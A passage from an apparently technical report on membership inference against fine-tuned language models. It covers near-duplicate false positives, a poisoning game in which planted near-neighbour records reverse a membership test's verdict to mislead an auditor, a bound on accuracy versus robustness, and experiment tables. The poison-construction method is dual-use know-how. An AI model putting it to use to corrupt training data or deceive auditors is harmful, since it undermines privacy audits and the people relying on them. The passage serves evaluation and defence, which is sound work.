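Such tests can fail without any interference. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* reports an experiment on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on news articles, many of which appear on the web in several slightly different versions. The experiment tested LiRA on articles that were absent from the training data although another version was present. With the cut-off set for a 1% false-positive rate, LiRA classified 99.7% of them as members. Removing near-identical articles and retraining did not solve the problem,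 because versions just different enough to stay in still produced false-positive rates above 90% with the cut-off set for 5%.

The overall error rate depends on how often another version is present. If α is the rate the tester intended, β is the rate when another version is in the data, and π is the share of absent records for which that is so, then

actual FPR = (1 − π)·α + π·β

With α at 1% and β at 99.7%, the actual rate is 2% if π is 1% and about 11% if π is 10%. The test still reliably detects that the model saw some version of the article, with an AUC of 0.98. The paper recommends that auditors report this and decline to say whether the exact record was in the training data, unless they can rule out near-duplicates.

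Mangaokar and colleagues study people who exploit this weakness on purpose. To avoid arguments about trivial differences, they count a text as a member if the training data contains it or a close neighbour of it. They try several definitions of a neighbour, such as a text that shares seven consecutive tokens with the target. Their game has three parties:

1. The attacker chooses a target text.
2. The challenger draws two training sets, one in which the target counts as a member and one in which it does not.
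3. The attacker replaces a limited number of records in each set, without changing whether the target counts as a member.
4. The challenger picks one of the two sets at random and trains on it.
5. An arbiter, who stands for a judge or an auditor, applies a membership test to the model.
6. The attacker wins if the arbiter's answer is wrong.

The attacker builds a poison by changing a text one token at a time. To make an absent text look present, the attacker starts from a real neighbour of the target and swaps tokens until the result no longer counts as a neighbour, with each swap keeping the model's internal response as close as possible to its response to the target. To make a present text look absent, the attacker starts from an unrelated text and changes it only until it counts as a neighbour.

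From this Mangaokar and colleagues derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the test gives a target an average score of 5 when it is a member and 2 when it is not, a gap of 3. A perfect poison for the first case counts as a neighbour but affects the score like an unrelated text, so the member's average falls to 2. A perfect poison for the second case does the reverse, and the non-member's average rises to 5. The gap is now −3. Real poisons are imperfect, and if each misses its goal by 0.5, the two averages are 2.5 and 4.5 and the gap is −2. In general,

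gap with poisoning + gap without poisoning ≤ δ

where δ is the total error of the two kinds of poison. If δ is small, a test that separates members well on clean data must give strongly reversed answers on poisoned data. The theorem does not show that good poisons exist. For that, Mangaokar and colleagues rely on experiments.

They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 target records of personal details, and held out another 500 records. They used one poison for each member and ten for each non-member. The table gives the AUC of two tests, one that uses the model's loss and one that compares that loss with a second model's.

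| What counts as a neighbour | Loss test, clean | Loss test, poisoned | Comparison test, clean | Comparison test, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself only | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Shares seven consecutive tokens | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Small number of edits | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

As the theorem predicts, the comparison test was the best of five on clean data and the worst under poisoning, for every definition. Poisoning also reversed the results of a method that pools evidence over a whole dataset. Under the seven-token definition, the method's p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for real members and fell from 0.95 to below 0.001 for non-members.

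The false negatives arise partly from the definition of membership. A text that shares seven tokens with the target but is otherwise unrelated makes the target a "member", although the model has learned almost nothing about it. Classifying the target as a non-member is then arguably correct. To cause these false negatives, an attacker must also replace every neighbour of the target in the training data. An author who controls the only copy of a passage could do that, but nobody could do it for a passage that appears on a hundred websites.

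The false positives are more worrying because the attacker only has to add about ten records. Under the strictest definition, these records hardly need optimising. Copies of the target with the case of some letters flipped lowered the loss test's AUC to 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the optimised poisons. Near-duplicates can cause the same problem without an attacker.

An arbiter who knew that every target had poisons could reverse the scores, and an AUC of 0.02 would then be nearly perfect evidence. The attack works because the arbiter doesn't know about the poisons. By contrast, someone who poisons data to learn about a patient knows exactly which records they planted and can include the same ones in their shadow models. Access to training data can therefore make a test much more informative for the person who planted the poisons and much less trustworthy for everyone else.

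The clean tests were already weak, and none of the five uses a large set of shadow models. Mangaokar and colleagues did not test pretraining because of the cost. But the false positives on news articles came from LiRA itself, so a stronger test is unlikely to fix them.

### What a passive result supports

An evaluator who has run only passive attacks can report that a particular attack, using a stated number of shadow models, identified a certain share of members at a certain FPR in models trained in a certain way without interference. This share is a lower limit on the leakage because a stronger passive attack could find more. It is also an average, which gives little information about the risk to the most exposed person.

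If the passive test finds serious leakage, the owner can act without running an active one. The active test matters when the passive result is reassuring, because poisoning makes the most difference for the records that look safest. A developer who follows Jebreel and Sánchez's precautions could accurately report a very low TPR for LiRA and still not know how much someone who contributes training records would learn.

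A passive test is enough for comparing passive attacks. It is also a reasonable basis for releasing a model if the owner controls the source of every record, built the starting model or got it from a trusted source, and will test again after retraining. Other situations call for an active test, and the right one depends on who could interfere.

| Situation | What the evaluator should simulate |
|---|---|
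| The data comes from the web or from public contributors | Mislabelled copies of ordinary records, planted before the owner's usual filters run |
| Organisations pool their data | One party gives all its records the same label |
| Parties train by exchanging updates | A participant who raises the loss on chosen records in every round |
| The developer fine-tunes a downloaded model | Starting weights tampered to expose chosen records, with the fine-tuning method the developer really uses |
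| Someone offers a membership test as evidence | Near-copies of records that the model never saw |

An evaluator who lacks the resources for these tests can still state that the result assumes no outsider contributed data and nobody tampered with the starting model. The model's owner can usually check this assumption, and readers can decide whether to believe it. If it is false and the tests are impractical, a differential privacy guarantee with a small epsilon is the only available option that limits what a poisoner can learn without anyone having to guess the poisons.
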